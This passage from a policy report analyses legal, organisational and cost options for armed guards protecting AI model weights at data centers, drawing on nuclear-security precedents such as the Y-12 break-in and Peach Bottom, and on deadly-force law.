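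Key destruction fails if the thief captured the key earlier or copied the weights from a running machine, where they may be unencrypted. It also makes sabotage easier, since anyone who trips the alarm can shut the service down. The statute should still require a key-destruction system at every designated site, with safeguards against false alarms, because it gives guards much less reason to shoot.

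This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much encryption could reduce the expected deaths from a theft. Suppose a thief has a 40 percent chance of escaping if nobody shoots him. If the weights are not encrypted, the stolen copy has a 90 percent chance of working, so the chance that a working copy gets away is 36 percent. If the weights are encrypted and guards destroy the key, the copy has only a 5 percent chance of working, and the chance that a working copy gets away falls to 2 percent. Suppose also that one in a hundred escaped working copies leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The theft then causes 360 deaths on average without encryption and 20 with it.

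On these numbers, shooting him would save lives on average even after the guards had destroyed the key. But relying on averages is dangerous, because a large enough imagined catastrophe would justify shooting almost anyone who runs away with a bag. *Tennessee v. Garner* requires probable cause to think the suspect himself is dangerous. In the example, the chance that his escape leads to deaths is 0.36 percent without encryption and 0.02 percent with it, both far below probable cause. A court might decide differently if the model had a proven ability to help make weapons and the thief was known to work for a terrorist group, but the guard would need to know both facts.

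### A rule on deadly force

Congress has three main choices on deadly force. It could allow it only in defense of life, as at the oil reserve, which is the easiest rule to teach and to defend in court. It could allow guards to shoot to prevent the theft of certain weights, as the Energy Department does for nuclear material. The best argument for that rule is that guards wouldn't hesitate and thieves would know the risk. Or it could keep the defense-of-life rule but specify situations in which guards may assume that lives are in danger.

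The last choice has a good precedent. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Deadly Force by Licensee Guards to Prevent Theft* (1988), the commission's staff gave guidance to private companies that held large amounts of nuclear material usable in weapons. It described five situations that would warrant deadly force:

- a determined, violent assault on the facility or a shipment
- visibly armed intruders who have secretly entered the protected area and are breaking into places that hold the material
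- intruders, armed or not, who are placing explosives near a vault or building that holds the material
- visibly armed intruders who enter the protected area
- visibly armed people who stop a vehicle carrying the material, or try to

In every situation except the violent assault, guards could shoot only if the people had ignored warnings. The guards did not have to leave cover or wait for the attackers to fire first. The staff based all of this on the threat to life. None of the five situations covers an unarmed thief running away, so even private guards protecting material for nuclear bombs had no general permission to shoot one.

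Most of the list would suit a statute for model weights. An armed intruder who ignores a warning endangers the guards, whatever he came to steal. Explosives need more care, because a blast at a server hall doesn't spread radioactive material. If people are inside, guards should be able to shoot to stop the bomber. If the hall is empty and nobody is nearby, only property is at risk, and the defense-of-life rule would not allow guards to shoot.

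The 1988 letter was staff guidance, so it could not change state law on homicide. If Congress put a similar list into a statute, guards and prosecutors would have a firmer rule. The statute would give guards what they most need against armed raiders and avoid a rule on property that courts might strike down after the first shooting.

If Congress still wanted an exception for theft, it should limit the exception to models that an official has named in advance, after finding that a stolen copy would probably lead to deaths and that no comparable model is available elsewhere. A guard should also have to see the person take the storage device from the hall, know that destroying the key has failed, and give a warning if possible. So few cases would meet all these conditions that the exception may not be worth the mistakes it would encourage.

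### Liability, investigations, money and expiry

The drone bill before the U.S. Congress would treat an authorized action by a company's guard as a federal action "for purposes of liability protection". A statute for armed guards should also let injured people sue the United States, as the law on armed pilots does, and make the company reimburse the government for its losses. This would give guards some protection and let injured people recover damages, while still giving the company a reason to train its guards well.

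The NRC's 2023 rule, in the Federal Register, is a more useful guide to reporting requirements than the drone bill. It requires nuclear plants to notify the commission of actual or imminent hostile action, and of lost or stolen machine guns and similar weapons. It also made reports of suspicious activity mandatory, because plants had sent them inconsistently when they were voluntary. The agency should also publish the number of arrests, shootings and complaints each year. It should keep the names of certified guards secret, which the drone bill doesn't clearly do, because a foreign intelligence service could use a public list to find people to bribe.

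After a shooting, the guard should lose his weapon and powers until an investigation ends, as at the oil reserve, but the site's managers should not choose the investigators. The FBI should investigate, the company should have to preserve all its video, and state prosecutors should get the same evidence. The agency that certified the guard may share the blame, so it should have no control over the investigation.

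The simplest funding rule is that the company pays for its guards and covers the agency's costs through fees. That would answer part of Christabel Randolph's criticism of the drone bill. She told the Daily Caller News Foundation that, because a few companies own the largest data centers, the bill would result in a "federally subsidized security perimeter". The case for public money is strongest when a small developer's model is unexpectedly dangerous. The government could then lend the developer guards or pay to move the weights.

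An expiry date would force Congress to look at how guards had used their powers, but Congress might also let the law lapse while the danger remained, as it did with the chemical-plant program. A statute for guards could last five years. In the final year, guards at existing sites would keep their powers but the agency would approve no new sites, which would give companies time to move the weights or hire local police.

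### Constitutional objections

Congress can regulate interstate commerce, but trespass is usually a local matter. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it was too remote from commerce. A federal crime of entering a weight facility would be easier to defend. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Court read the federal arson law to cover buildings in active commercial use, but not an ordinary private home. The statute should therefore require prosecutors to prove that the facility was in commercial use. A company laboratory would probably qualify even before it sold its latest model. Congress could also cite its defense powers as a second basis for the law.

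Another objection is that only the government should use force on the public's behalf. The Supreme Court has limited what Congress may hand to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it rejected a law that let a majority of coal producers set working conditions for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because the agency kept control of the decisions. These cases concern making rules and setting charges, so they offer only indirect guidance on guns and arrests. But they suggest a safe design in which the government draws the boundary, writes the rules on force, certifies each guard and can disarm him, while the company employs him and assigns his shifts. Railroad police and section 161k guards have worked under government rules for decades, which also supports this design.

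The Constitution also prescribes how the government appoints its officers. A court might decide that a guard with continuing federal arrest authority holds a federal office, even though a company pays him. The secretary of energy could reduce this risk by personally signing each guard's certification, since Congress may let the head of a department appoint lesser officers. Signing would take little time if only a few hundred guards needed certification.

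The statute should also say that guards are bound by the Constitution whenever they use powers the statute grants them. Courts would probably hold this anyway, but injured people shouldn't have to litigate for years to establish it.

Congress has already overridden state gun laws for guards at nuclear plants, and its power to do the same for a commercial site seems fairly secure, though states may object that it is doing so for the benefit of wealthy companies. Congress can't order local police to help the guards, because the Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that it may not require state officers to carry out a federal program. A statute could pay a sheriff to train with the guards, but it couldn't require him to arrive within 5 minutes.

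Congress can meet some of the states' concerns by overriding only the state laws on weapons and guard licensing that conflict with the program. State laws on murder, assault and labor relations should remain in force. The governor and state police should also receive confidential notice of each designation and a chance to object before it takes effect.

### What Congress was considering in 2026

No bill described in the available congressional documents from 2026 would give armed guards at private AI facilities this set of powers. S. 4380 comes closest, but it deals only with drones. The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), H.R. 8711, would require a strategy for defending data centers and protecting the communities around them. Another bill would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook that includes protections for model weights, according to ExecutiveGov.

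The annual defense authorization bill is probably the best vehicle, because Congress passes one every year. CBS News reported that the drone bill builds on counter-drone provisions in the defense act for fiscal 2026. In June 2026, Representative Erin Houchin filed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), apparently for the next defense bill. The amendment would have the Defense Department build and test highly secure data centers, study how to protect weights from theft and sabotage, and report to Congress within a year. It covers physical security but doesn't mention guards' legal powers, which could be added to the study with one more sentence.

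Obernolte's broader AI bill could also include the provisions on guards, but a dispute over another part of the bill could delay them for years. House leaders have also shown little interest in data center legislation. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, was unsure that a federal law was necessary, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Judiciary Committee, which would normally handle a new federal crime, pulled a bill to limit lawsuits over data centers' environmental reviews after Representative Thomas Massie said he would vote against it "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law".

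That objection would apply more strongly to a bill giving AI companies' guards federal powers. Congress might find it easier to pass the entry offense first, since it protects the sites without arming anyone, and consider the guards after the Defense Department has studied them. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

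## Should the force be public or private?

Congress could give the powers of an armed force to government officers or to guards that an AI company employs or hires. Both kinds of force have failed at sites that needed strong protection, and neither has a clearly better record. In the worst failures by private guards, the officials responsible for overseeing the guards had relied on information from the guards' employers.

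### The case for each

The main argument for government officers is that anyone who may shoot people to protect the public should answer to the public. A government officer doesn't depend on the company's security manager for promotion and usually cannot strike. An agency can train all its officers to the same standard and move them between sites. People may also obey a police officer more readily than a company employee. The railroads' deputies in the Pullman strike show the risk of giving public powers to a company's own employees.

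Company guards know the building better than officers from a government agency do. A guard who has worked at a server hall for three years knows which engineers come in at night and which door alarm goes off in heavy rain. A company can also hire and dismiss guards faster than an agency can, and put extra guards on duty the week it finishes training a new model.

The company also has a strong reason to protect the weights, since it loses sales if a rival gets them. But if a stolen model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on guards. A security firm has even less incentive to protect the weights, because it doesn't own them and may earn more by putting fewer guards on each shift.

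### The break-in at Y-12

In 2012, private contractors supplied the guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for the Energy Department. The complex planned to spend about $150 million on security that fiscal year. Early on July 28, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the uranium building, hung banners, painted slogans and splattered what they said was human blood. Guards took more than two hours to stop them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Breached at HEU Facility*.

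The DOE Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reconstructed the night in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012). Several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent a guard to look. An officer inside the building checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose because intruders can see where such a camera points. The camera showed the protesters cutting a fence, but he didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers.

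The first guard to arrive stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call and noticed the protesters only when they walked over to surrender. He did not draw his gun, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. His supervisor then arrived and told him to keep watch while the supervisor put on protective gear, but the guard looked away at other parts of the site.

Equipment had failed too. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone, was broken. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because staff tested only whether it was sending a signal.

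One contractor ran the site and its alarms, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but they said they could no longer make the contractor repair it because federal policy relied on contractors to assess themselves. The officials' reports to headquarters drew on those self-assessments, and headquarters rated the site highly.

The break-in is good evidence that private guards with federal powers can perform badly, but weaker evidence that federal guards would have done better. Federal guards would have had the same broken camera, and federal employees were among those who let it stay broken.

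Afterward, the site repaired most of its critical equipment and began adding barriers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites, put the guards under the contractor that ran the alarms. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*, the NNSA also gave that contractor 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract, citing the guards' failure to intervene while the protesters used their bolt cutters.

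False alarms took longer to fix. Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on a new alarm system but connected it to old sensors, and false or nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent. They still averaged more than 35 percent of all alarms between May 2012 and July 2014, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). Guards who keep responding to false alarms are likely to respond more slowly, whether their employer is public or private.

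At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rogers, complained that only a few guards and no federal officials had been fired. He contrasted this with the Air Force, which mistakenly flew nuclear weapons from one base to another in 2007. Defense Secretary Robert Gates later removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. A military force can therefore fail as badly as a contractor, but the government can hold military leaders responsible more directly.

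### Tests that the guards saw in advance

Y-12's guards had also defended the site in four mock attacks on June 26, 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four, but they won them all, which made the federal site manager suspicious. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the DOE Office of Inspector General, found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but the investigators concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

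Several current and former guards told the investigators that such leaks went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the mock attackers would target. They also said some guards had disabled the laser equipment that registers hits by taking out the batteries or smearing mud on the sensors. The investigators found these accounts credible, but no documents confirmed them, and two employees accused of leaking information denied it. The guard company had also helped plan the tests it took part in.

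A similar leak happened a month after the 2012 break-in. A federal inspector riding in a patrol car found a copy of a written test that guards were due to take the next day. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), supervisors had shared the questions and answers as a training aid. The inspectors had sent the test to the site contractor for comment because federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guard work to check it themselves.

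An agency that certifies guards for model weights would therefore need some staff who have worked as guards. It should keep the guards and their managers out of planning the mock attacks. The only exception should be a safety officer who is sworn to secrecy and takes no part in the defense.

### Sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a private nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2007 its owner, Exelon, hired guards from Wackenhut, whose affiliate had guarded Y-12 during the 2003 tests. That March, a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the government's inspectors at the plant. He reported that guards were sleeping on duty because of overtime and 12-hour shifts, that they feared retaliation if they complained, and that Exelon's managers knew.

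The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) describes what happened next. The commission (NRC) passed the concerns to Exelon without naming the writer, and accepted the company's reply that it could not substantiate them. NRC inspectors checked the plant's security that spring and found no sleeping guards, but they had not adjusted the inspection to look for what the letter described. In September a television reporter showed the commission video footage of guards asleep in the room where they wait between patrols. Guards in that room had to be ready to respond to an attack.

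The NRC's chairman admitted that "the NRC missed it and the plant missed it" when guards slept on duty, according to the Daily Record/Sunday News' *Agency missed sleeping guards* (2008). Exelon decided to replace Wackenhut's guards with its own employees at all ten of its nuclear plants by July 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Exelon to replace security force at nuclear plants*. A private owner can thus replace a whole force within months, but Exelon acted only after a guard filmed colleagues asleep.

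Guards at a weight facility would face the same boredom, since they might wait years for a raid that never comes. Unannounced visits at night and limits on overtime would help. Guards should also be able to report problems to someone at the certifying agency who investigates without first asking the company whether the complaint is true.

### Whether to make the Energy Department's guards federal employees

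The Energy Department considered replacing its contract guards with federal ones before the Y-12 break-in. A coalition of guard unions wanted this, mainly to get the early retirement that federal law enforcement officers have. A dispute over new combat and fitness standards, which threatened the careers of older guards, contributed to a 44-day strike at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas in 2007. The watchdog group POGO (2007) also wanted federal guards. It wrote that after an earlier strike the department had discussed backup from a Marine unit trained to protect nuclear weapons, but had never put a plan in place.

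GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) compared federal and contract guards for six Department of Energy sites, which had more than 2,000 contract guards in total, and found neither option clearly better. Contractors seemed able to hire and dismiss people faster. Federal guards could not strike and could move between sites more easily. But the department had managed strikes with replacement guards, and it could improve pensions or standardize equipment without changing the guards' employer.

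The department already employed 363 federal agents to escort its nuclear convoys. They had 21 weeks of basic training and spent about a third of their working time in training, far more than most of the contract guards. This is a point in favor of a federal force, though Congress could require the same training of private guards.

Switching to federal guards might also have lost the Department of Energy experienced people, because existing guards would have had to compete for their own jobs, with preference for veterans. The department decided against the switch in January 2009 and later testified that it could address many of the concerns while keeping contractors. The 2012 break-in at Y-12 casts doubt on how well it did so, although strikes and pensions had little to do with the failures that night.

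### Airport screening after 2001

Airport screening is the largest recent case of the government taking over private security work. Before September 11, 2001, airlines hired private firms to search passengers. Pay was poor, and turnover averaged 126 percent a year at 19 large airports. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001. Within about a year, the TSA had federal screeners at nearly every commercial airport, and turnover fell sharply.

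In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Private screeners missed about 20 percent of test objects in 1987, but the two figures are not comparable because the later testers tried harder to hide the objects.

The few airports that kept private screeners under TSA rules offer a better comparison. In leaked results from 2006, federal screeners missed about 75 percent of simulated bombs and bomb parts in Los Angeles and 60 percent in Chicago, while private screeners in San Francisco missed about 20 percent. But San Francisco tested its screeners more often, which may explain much of the difference. In 2012 GAO also found differences between private and federal screeners, but could not attribute the differences to who employed the screeners.

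San Francisco's screening record is flawed because, in 2003 and 2004, staff of both the TSA and the private company followed undercover testers on security cameras and warned the screeners. Since federal employees took part, a public force would need outside testers just as much as a private one. Contract guards at federal buildings, who like San Francisco's screeners worked under federal supervision, missed about half of the test items.

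Federal guards can go unpaid during a government shutdown, a risk that private staffing mostly avoids. In the shutdown of early 2019, TSA screeners had to work without pay, and on the worst day about one in ten did not turn up. Private screeners at San Francisco's airport were still paid. A federal force guarding model weights would need funding that continues through a shutdown.

### Protesters and critics

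Guards at a weight facility will meet far more protesters, lost drivers and curious neighbors than raiders. Some neighbors oppose data centers, and some people object to AI itself. The Y-12 intruders were also protesters. The guard who reached them first later defended his restraint, telling Oak Ridge Today that they were unarmed and followed his orders, and that he had no need to point a gun at them.

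He was probably right about the gun, but he couldn't know what was in the backpacks. He could have kept his distance, ordered the protesters to leave the bags alone, and watched their hands until help came. Guards at a weight facility should practice such encounters as often as they practice gunfights. A noisy protest at one gate could also be cover for a raid at another, which is a reason to keep the armed team back and send unarmed staff to talk to the crowd.

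The layout of the site can make these decisions easier. People may march, shout and film on the public road, and guards should leave them alone unless the protesters threaten someone or block an emergency route. If someone climbs the outer fence, guards should warn him and then hold him for the police. They have more reason to fear an attack if he cuts through an inner fence at night, but even then they may shoot only if he appears to threaten a life.

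GAO found that 26 guards at the Energy Department's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, about 5 percent of the guard force, also held state police powers and handled ordinary crime. This left the rest free to protect nuclear material. A large facility that holds model weights could similarly assign most contact with the public to a few officers.

Guards also need rules on monitoring critics of AI. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes an alert from a police intelligence center in Philadelphia. The center's staff had searched social media for posts against data centers and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of possible extremist violence. Their examples included a post about wanting to "burn down" data centers, but also references to the novel *Dune*. They acknowledged having no specific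 information about plans to attack data centers in the area.

Some police caution is reasonable, since someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data center. But a file on everyone who dislikes AI would not help guards find the few dangerous people, and it could frighten others out of speaking. Either a public or a private force might conduct such surveillance. The Philadelphia center is part of a police department, and in 2010 Governor Ed Rendell of Pennsylvania apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling.

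A company has more temptation than a public force to misuse surveillance, because the people its guards watch may include journalists, union organizers and former employees. A sensible rule would let guards record threats, attempts to enter and repeated testing of the fence, but not opinions or attendance at lawful protests. They should delete a record after, say, 90 days unless the police are using it in an investigation. An outside auditor should check the files, since the people in them will rarely know the files exist.

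### Who controls the building in a dispute

An armed company force could keep out officials who have a legal right to enter. In 1989 the FBI wanted to look for evidence of environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, a government-owned nuclear weapons plant in Colorado run by a contractor. To get in, agents arranged a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat, then produced their search warrant once they were inside. Guards at a facility holding model weights could obstruct an inspection without threatening anyone, for example by spending two hours checking an inspector's papers while someone inside deleted test records.

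But raiders could pretend to be inspectors, so guards need time to check. The law could require guards to call a number that the certifying agency maintains, and to admit the officials within 15 minutes after the agency confirms who they are. A guard who knowingly blocked a lawful search would lose his certification, and the company would face a fine.

A federal force creates the opposite danger. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drop contract terms that barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that he set a February 27 deadline. Anthropic refused, despite his threats to stop using its products, label it a "supply chain risk" and use the Defense Production Act to force the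 change.

None of those threats involved entering the company's buildings. But suppose soldiers under Hegseth's command had been guarding Anthropic's servers that week. Ordering them to lock out the engineers and take the weights would probably have been illegal without a statute authorizing it, as President Truman's seizure of the steel mills was. But it might have been legal to withdraw the soldiers and leave the weights without armed protection, and the company would have had to negotiate knowing that.

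The agreement between the company and the agency could include some protections. Federal guards should have no passwords or encryption keys, so that controlling the building doesn't give them the model. They should need a court order to exclude the company's staff, except during an emergency. The agency should also have to give 90 days' notice before it withdraws, which is enough time to move the weights or bring in other guards. It would help if the guards came from a department that does not buy AI models, though this offers little protection if the president is personally involved in a dispute with the company.

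### Two mixed designs

One compromise is the design already suggested for a statute, in which the company provides the guards and a federal agency certifies them. This keeps the company's knowledge of the site and avoids creating a new federal force. Peach Bottom shows that a regulator can miss a serious problem even with inspectors on site. The agency would need the power to set deadlines for repairs and to make the company pay for extra guards until the repairs are done.

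Certification also gives the government some leverage in a dispute, because suspending it would disarm the guards, and that would hurt the company almost as much as withdrawing a federal force would. The statute should therefore list the grounds for suspension and require written reasons. A company should be able to get a court hearing within days, while guards accused of misconduct stay off duty.

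The other compromise would combine private access control with a federal response team. Company guards would check badges, receive deliveries and deal with visitors. Federal officers would wait in a separate building on the site and respond only to attacks. The company would control routine entry, but the people most likely to shoot someone would be public officers.

The risk is confusion between the two groups, as happened at Y-12 when different contractors ran the alarms and the guards. If a camera on the north fence fails, the company must repair it, but the federal officers rely on it, and each group may assume the other has sent someone to watch the gap. The federal commander should be able to order the repair and post a company guard there until it is done. The commander should also take charge of both groups as soon as the alarm sounds. Company guards need a direct line to the federal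 team, because calling their own manager first could take one of the eight minutes that intruders need to reach the servers.

The guards at the door would also be alone until the team arrived. If that takes 3 minutes, they need either their own rifles or a bulletproof booth from which they can lock the inner doors. The booth is probably better in a city, since it keeps most of the guns with the federal team.

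Certified private guards are probably easier to start with, because an agency can test an existing force sooner than it can recruit a new one. A federal team has a stronger claim to legitimacy and would be the better choice if guards were ever allowed to shoot to prevent theft. In that case, a public officer should decide whether to fire, under rules that the company did not help write.

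## What would each option cost?

The legal routes differ less in total cost than in who pays. Keeping ten armed responders on duty day and night would cost a company about $8 million a year in pay and benefits, assuming $150,000 per guard. Commanders, equipment, insurance and mock attacks would bring the total to about $11 million. That is a small expense for the owner of a large data center but a heavy one for a small laboratory.

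### Staffing ten posts

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. If vacation, illness and training keep each guard away from the post for 11 weeks a year, the number rises to 4.2 × 52/41, or about 5.3. Ten posts therefore need about 53 people.

More training requires more guards. Agents who escort nuclear convoys spend a third of their working time training. If a company's guards did the same and took six weeks of leave, the company would need 71 guards to staff ten posts.

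The assumed cost of $150,000 a year per guard covers wages, overtime, payroll taxes, health insurance, a pension and recruitment. Fifty-three guards at that rate cost $7.95 million a year. Each additional $10,000 per guard adds $530,000 to the total. Security firms often bill by the hour, and the equivalent rate is about $91 an hour for each post.

The cost of a mobilized National Guard member gives a rough check. The Congressional Budget Office's letter *Estimating the Costs of Troop Deployments to U.S. Cities* (2026) puts the extra pay, housing allowance and retirement contributions at about $95,000 per member a year and health care at about $9,100. At that rate, 53 people would cost $5.5 million a year. An AI company would probably pay more, because it would want guards with tactical experience and many AI laboratories are in expensive cities. At $200,000 each, the 53 guards would cost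 $10.6 million a year.

### Commanders, equipment and other posts

The table adds the other expenses of a response force. All the prices are assumptions, so a company should replace them with real quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten responder posts | 53 people at $150,000 | $7.95 million |
| A commander on every shift | 5.3 people at $180,000 | $0.95 million |
| Weapons, armor and radios | $15,000 per person, replaced every five years | $0.17 million |
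| Vehicles | Four at $100,000, replaced every five years, plus $20,000 each to run | $0.16 million |
| Shooting range and ammunition | $5,000 per person | $0.29 million |
| Mock attack | One a year | $0.50 million |
| Liability insurance | No previous shootings | $1.00 million |
| Total | | $11.02 million |

Pay makes up about four-fifths of the total. If weapons and vehicles cost twice as much, the total would rise by only 3 percent. The cost of insurance is the least certain, and one wrongful shooting could raise the premium several times.

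Because pay is the main expense, better barriers can save money. If mock attacks showed that six responders behind stronger walls and doors did as well as ten, the company could cut four posts, which cost about $3.2 million a year. Avoiding that expense for ten years is worth about $22 million today at a 7 percent discount rate, so the company could reasonably spend up to that much on the barriers.

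The figure of ten responders comes from the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets that minimum for nuclear power plants. These responders must stay inside the protected area and may not have other duties that could interfere with their response, so plants need additional people for routine work. The rule requires two alarm stations with an operator always in each, armed patrols, and searches of nearly everyone who enters. At least two people, one of them armed, must conduct the searches at vehicle checkpoints on the plant's outer land.

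A weight facility that copied this arrangement might add two alarm operators, two people at the vehicle gate, two on patrol and one at the door. Staffing those seven posts would take another 37 people and bring the total to about $17 million a year. But large data centers usually already pay people to watch cameras and check badges, so $11 million is a better estimate of what an armed response adds.

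Public security budgets are only a loose guide to these costs. The 2015 court security contracts averaged about $850,000 per facility, roughly the cost of staffing one post around the clock, but many courthouses are small and close at night. Y-12's security budget for fiscal year 2012 was about $150 million, nearly 14 times the cost of the ten-responder force, but it covered a whole nuclear weapons site.

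### Cheaper rules for nuclear plants

The ten-responder minimum may not last. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would let each plant determine its own minimum. A plant could also rely partly on the police or other outside responders, or entirely on them with the commission's approval. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year.

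Critics think this goes too far. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calls the proposal "a throwback to a time when dangerous complacency about terrorism threats ruled the day" in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the whole rule to save $45.2 million to $51.8 million a year, almost all of it for the industry. That averages less than $1 million a year for each of the country's roughly 55 plants, or about the cost of staffing one guard post around the clock. Some of the savings come from changes to drug testing and paperwork. Either the commission doesn't expect most plants to dismiss many guards, or its estimate leaves out such cuts.

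Plants not yet built could save more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) estimated that using fewer armed responders and moving the second alarm station off site could save more than $200 million at a 7 percent discount rate, or $400 million at 3 percent. These totals do not give a price per guard. For comparison, ten responder posts that together cost $8 million a year for 30 years have a present value of about $99 million at 7 percent and $156 million at 3 percent. A company planning a new facility for model weights could likewise design the building to need fewer guards.

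Relying on the police would save a facility that holds model weights nearly all of the $11 million, but the company would have to spend some of the savings on barriers that keep intruders out until officers arrive.

Cutting independent tests saves little compared with the cost of responders. Plant owners will take over the mock attacks that the NRC now leads, and the commission will observe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commission's inspection hours would fall from 287 a year to between 149 and 170. If those hours are per plant and each costs $300, the change saves $35,000 to $41,000 a year, about half a percent of the cost of ten responders. That saving is too small to justify giving up independent tests at a weight facility, given how often guards at Y-12 reportedly learned about tests in advance.

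### What soldiers cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that deploying 1,000 National Guard members to an American city in 2026 costs $18 million to $21 million a month, depending mainly on the local cost of living. At those rates, 53 members would cost $11.4 million to $13.4 million a year, compared with $8 million for the company's own guards.

Hotels and food account for much of the difference. In Washington, D.C., they make up $288 of the $607 that a Guard member costs each day. If 53 members all lived at home near the facility, they would cost about $5.5 million a year in pay and health care. But a governor could seldom find that many living nearby, especially if the site were remote.

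Soldiers away from home can also work longer hours. At 60 hours a week, 28 of them could staff ten posts for $6 million to $7 million a year. But tired guards may fall asleep on duty, as they did at Peach Bottom.

The government already pays regular troops, so the immediate extra cost of using them is lodging, food and transport. For Marines in Los Angeles, this came to $311 a day each, or about $6 million a year for 53. That figure understates the cost of a permanent post, because the Marine Corps would have to do without those people or recruit replacements.

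The estimates leave out equipment because the deployments so far have mostly involved foot patrols. A guard force with armored vehicles or anti-drone equipment would cost more. The estimates also leave out later veterans' benefits, which the office expects to be small.

A lawsuit that blocks a troop deployment may not reduce its cost. After the Chicago deployment stalled in court, 200 Texas Guard members remained on standby in Texas at a cost of about $4 million a month. If a governor or president relied on weak legal grounds to send troops to a facility holding model weights, taxpayers could end up paying for soldiers who were barred from guarding it.

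### Who pays under each route

The table compares the cost of staffing ten posts for a year, excluding equipment and insurance. The figures are based on an assumed $150,000 per private guard and $200,000 per federal officer.

| Route | Annual cost of ten posts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-infrastructure designation | $8 million | Company |
| Federal Protective Service | $10.6 million | The federal tenant, through fees |
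| Company guards deputized as marshals, with a career deputy on every shift | $9 million | Company for its guards; Marshals Service for its deputies |
| National Guard, away from home | $11.4 million to $13.4 million | State for state active duty; otherwise the federal government |
| Regular troops | $6 million beyond normal pay | Federal government |
| Defense contractor | $8 million | Company, or the government through the contract price |
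| Leased land on a base | $8 million | Company; the lease decides who pays for extra patrols |
| Government-owned site | $8 million to $10.6 million | Government, unless it charges the companies that use the site |
| New statute for company guards | $8 million | Company, plus fees for federal oversight |

When the company pays for the force, taxpayers still cover part of the cost. A profitable company can deduct guards' pay from its taxable income, like any other business expense, so at the 21 percent federal corporate rate, an $11 million force reduces its tax bill by about $2.3 million.

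Giving the company soldiers for free would be a much larger subsidy. The soldiers would also cost the public more than the company would pay for its own guards, so posting them permanently would be wasteful. The Guard is better value in a short emergency, because a company can't quickly hire and train 53 people for only 90 days of work. A 90-day posting of that size would cost about $3 million, and the state or the federal government could ask the company to repay it.

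A government contract can make a subsidy harder to see. If an agency hires a company to run a classified model and the guards also protect the company's commercial servers, the agency may pay to guard both. The contract should split the cost of the guards between the agency and the company according to what the guards protect.

The same problem could arise on military land. Nieberg reports that the Army is offering land to private developers in exchange for access to computing power. If the Army provided extra patrols and accepted less computing power in return, taxpayers would be paying for a company's guards, and the expense would not appear in any budget. The lease should state separate prices for the patrols and the computing power.

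Federal Protective Service officers would cost $10.6 million a year. An agency that rented four rooms to test AI models could hardly justify that expense, because the officers would mostly protect its landlord.

### Whether a company would pay by choice

A force that costs $11 million a year adds about half a percent of the construction price annually for a data center that costs $2 billion to build. A smaller business would not pay much less, because a small laboratory in a rented office needs as many people per post as a company with a huge server hall. The laboratory would usually do better to keep its weights at a larger company's guarded site.

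Affording a force is different from having a reason to buy one. The company breaks even when

annual chance of a raid = cost of the force / (share of raids it stops × loss from a successful raid).

Suppose a theft would cost the company $5 billion and the force stops 45 percent of raids that would otherwise succeed. The force pays for itself if the chance of a raid is at least 0.49 percent a year, or about 1 in 200. If the same theft would cost the whole country $100 billion, because the thief used the model in attacks, the force is worth its price to the public if the chance is at least about 1 in 4,000 a year. If the real chance is between the two, the company has no financial reason to pay for guards that the country would want it to have.

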